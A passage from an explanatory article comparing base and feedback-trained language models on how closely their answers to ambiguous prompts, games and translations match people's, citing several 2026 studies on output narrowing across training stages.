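| Feedback-trained, plain text, three examples | 0.369 | 0.359 |
| Base, plain text, three examples | 0.411 | 0.453 |

With identical prompts, the base versions were closer to people than the feedback-trained versions by 0.04 and 0.09. If the feedback-trained versions had kept their usual chat format with the same three examples, the gaps would have been 0.10 and 0.17, with the format accounting for roughly half of each. The format may also account for roughly half of Llama 2's 7.8-point gap, but nobody has run that comparison with matched prompts.

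The base versions were closer to people than the feedback-trained versions in some ways but not all. People gave emotions and internal states in 32.5% of their responses, compared with 23% to 24% for the base versions and 17% to 18% for the feedback-trained ones. But word associations made up 26% of people's responses and over 40% of every version's, and the base version of Qwen3 had the highest share, at 49%.

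Chlapanis and colleagues warn that this is not a clean causal test, because the base versions needed three examples to follow the task at all. Examples chosen to emphasise one kind of response shifted the base versions towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, but the feedback-trained versions by only 3 to 4. All the correlations are so far below 0.97 that feedback training can't be the main reason models differ from people here.

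A much larger comparison suggests that the effect depends on the situation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used 120 pairs of base and feedback-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. Each model's prediction was the probability it gave to each possible decision. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The base model was still the better predictor five times as often as the feedback-trained model when both received the same plain text, and the result was similar when both received the chat format.

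The feedback-trained models won the comparison by about four to one on single-round games and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues explain this by saying that feedback training teaches models to expect the behaviour people approve of. People come close to that behaviour in simple decisions, but after several rounds they retaliate, return favours and hold grudges.

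This explanation depends on there being a recommended choice that people roughly follow. The hawk prompt has none, because sorting sentences by animals is no more rational or polite than sorting them by places. Ambiguous prompts still resemble the rounds in how much feedback they give. A prompt with two labelled examples is like a first round, where feedback-trained models did better, and a long list of corrected answers is like the later rounds, where base models did better, as Llama 2's base version did on the logical rules. The results suggest that feedback training has no single effect on how closely models match people, but they are weaker evidence about which model would match them on AmbiBench.

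### One reading where the base model gave several

The case against the claim is stronger when models are judged against the spread of people's answers. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, 50 times each. An English translation can often express only one of the meanings, so it shows how the model read the Chinese. One phrase, literally "protect owner's cat", can mean either a cat that protects its owner or an instruction to protect the owner's cat.

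| Model | Base: cat protects owner | Base: protect the cat | Feedback-trained: cat protects owner | Feedback-trained: protect the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

Each of the four feedback-trained models gave the same reading all 50 times, but the two smaller models chose the opposite reading from the two larger ones, so at most two of the four can match the majority of Chinese readers. The base version of Qwen3 8B leaned towards protecting the cat, but its feedback-trained version never gave that reading, so the training did not simply strengthen the reading that was already ahead.

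Mo and colleagues did not measure how people divide between the readings, so it is unknown whether the base versions were closer to people. The two smaller base models would be closest if Chinese readers split evenly, while the two larger feedback-trained models would be closest if nearly all readers take the phrase as an instruction to protect the cat.

Much of the base models' variety also had nothing to do with ambiguity. The researchers measured it with semantic entropy, which is zero when all 50 translations mean the same and rises as the meanings spread out. For the dataset built for the study, whose sentences came mostly from language models, the averages for the five matched pairs were:

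| Version | Ambiguous sentences | Unambiguous sentences | Increase due to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.20 to 1.61 | 0.98 to 1.31 | 19% to 24% |
| Feedback-trained | 0.31 to 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.38 | 16% to 33% |

The base models' translations varied more on sentences with one meaning than the feedback-trained models' did on sentences with two. Mo and colleagues point out that ambiguity raised entropy by a larger absolute amount in base models. The percentage increase, however, was larger for the feedback-trained version in four of the five pairs. Some of the variation in base models' output is probably erratic translation rather than openness to several readings.

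### Which part of the training narrows the answers

To measure the narrowing without having to decide what people would say, a researcher can tell the model what the spread should be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models for single answers drawn from a stated distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They repeated each request 200 times and calculated the total variation distance between the stated shares *P* and the model's shares *Q*:

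$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and a model that always answered A would score 0.30 on this target. Feedback training raised the average distance over five targets from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

This effect does not require human ratings. Mistral's developer describes the model's training as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. For OLMo-2, whose developer released a version from every training stage, the distance was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.411 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and to 0.442 after training that rewards verifiably correct answers.

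Jang and colleagues also ruled out the prompt as the cause, at least for part of the training. They kept the prompt the same and added varying proportions of the change that training made to a model's weights back to the base model. The distance rose with the proportion added. For OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 125% of it. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on Qwen2.5, so the cause seems to be training on instructions in particular.

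The effect of the later stages is less certain. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models puzzles with several correct solutions and found that each model kept returning to one of them. In Olmo 3 7B Think, this tendency was stronger after preference training. But the developer's standing instructions had also changed at that stage, and when Hou and Tang kept them the same, they could no longer detect a clear effect. They didn't test the base model, so their result doesn't conflict with the narrowing that Jang and colleagues found in the first stage.

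A model whose answers have a narrow spread may still be able to give the other readings. In puzzles with six solutions, models gave the rarest one in 4% to 10% of their answers, but when Hou and Tang added clues that excluded the other five, they gave it at least 95% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o was off by 0.52 on average when it drew answers one at a time, but by 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single reply. So a user who suspects that a prompt is ambiguous may learn more by asking for the possible readings than by running the prompt again.

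The narrowing matters less to a user who only wants to be understood, since one person who reads the hawk prompt ten times will probably also give the same answer each time. Such a user needs to know whether the model's reading is the one most people would choose, and we can't learn that from any of the measures of spread.

### Comparing defaults directly

The studies by Chlapanis and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues come closest to a clean comparison of base and feedback-trained models, since both used matched pairs of models, identical prompts and people's own responses. But neither group asked which task an ambiguous prompt intends. Tamkin and colleagues put that question to people and models, but they did not have a cleanly matched pair of models.

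Researchers could fill the gap by rerunning AmbiBench's prompts about negation and proper nouns without naming the feature, and giving the same plain text to people, a base model and its feedback-trained version. If most people went by negation, feedback training that moved the model towards negation would have brought at least this default closer to people's, while training that only made the model more certain of proper nouns would have moved it further away.

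Outside researchers can compare base and feedback-trained versions of a model only if its developer publishes both. Chlapanis and colleagues could not get base versions of the leading models they studied, and the base versions of the two larger Gemma 3 models often failed to produce usable answers. The matched comparisons of default responses therefore come mostly from small models. Larger models may not behave the same way, given AmbiBench's results for curie and davinci.
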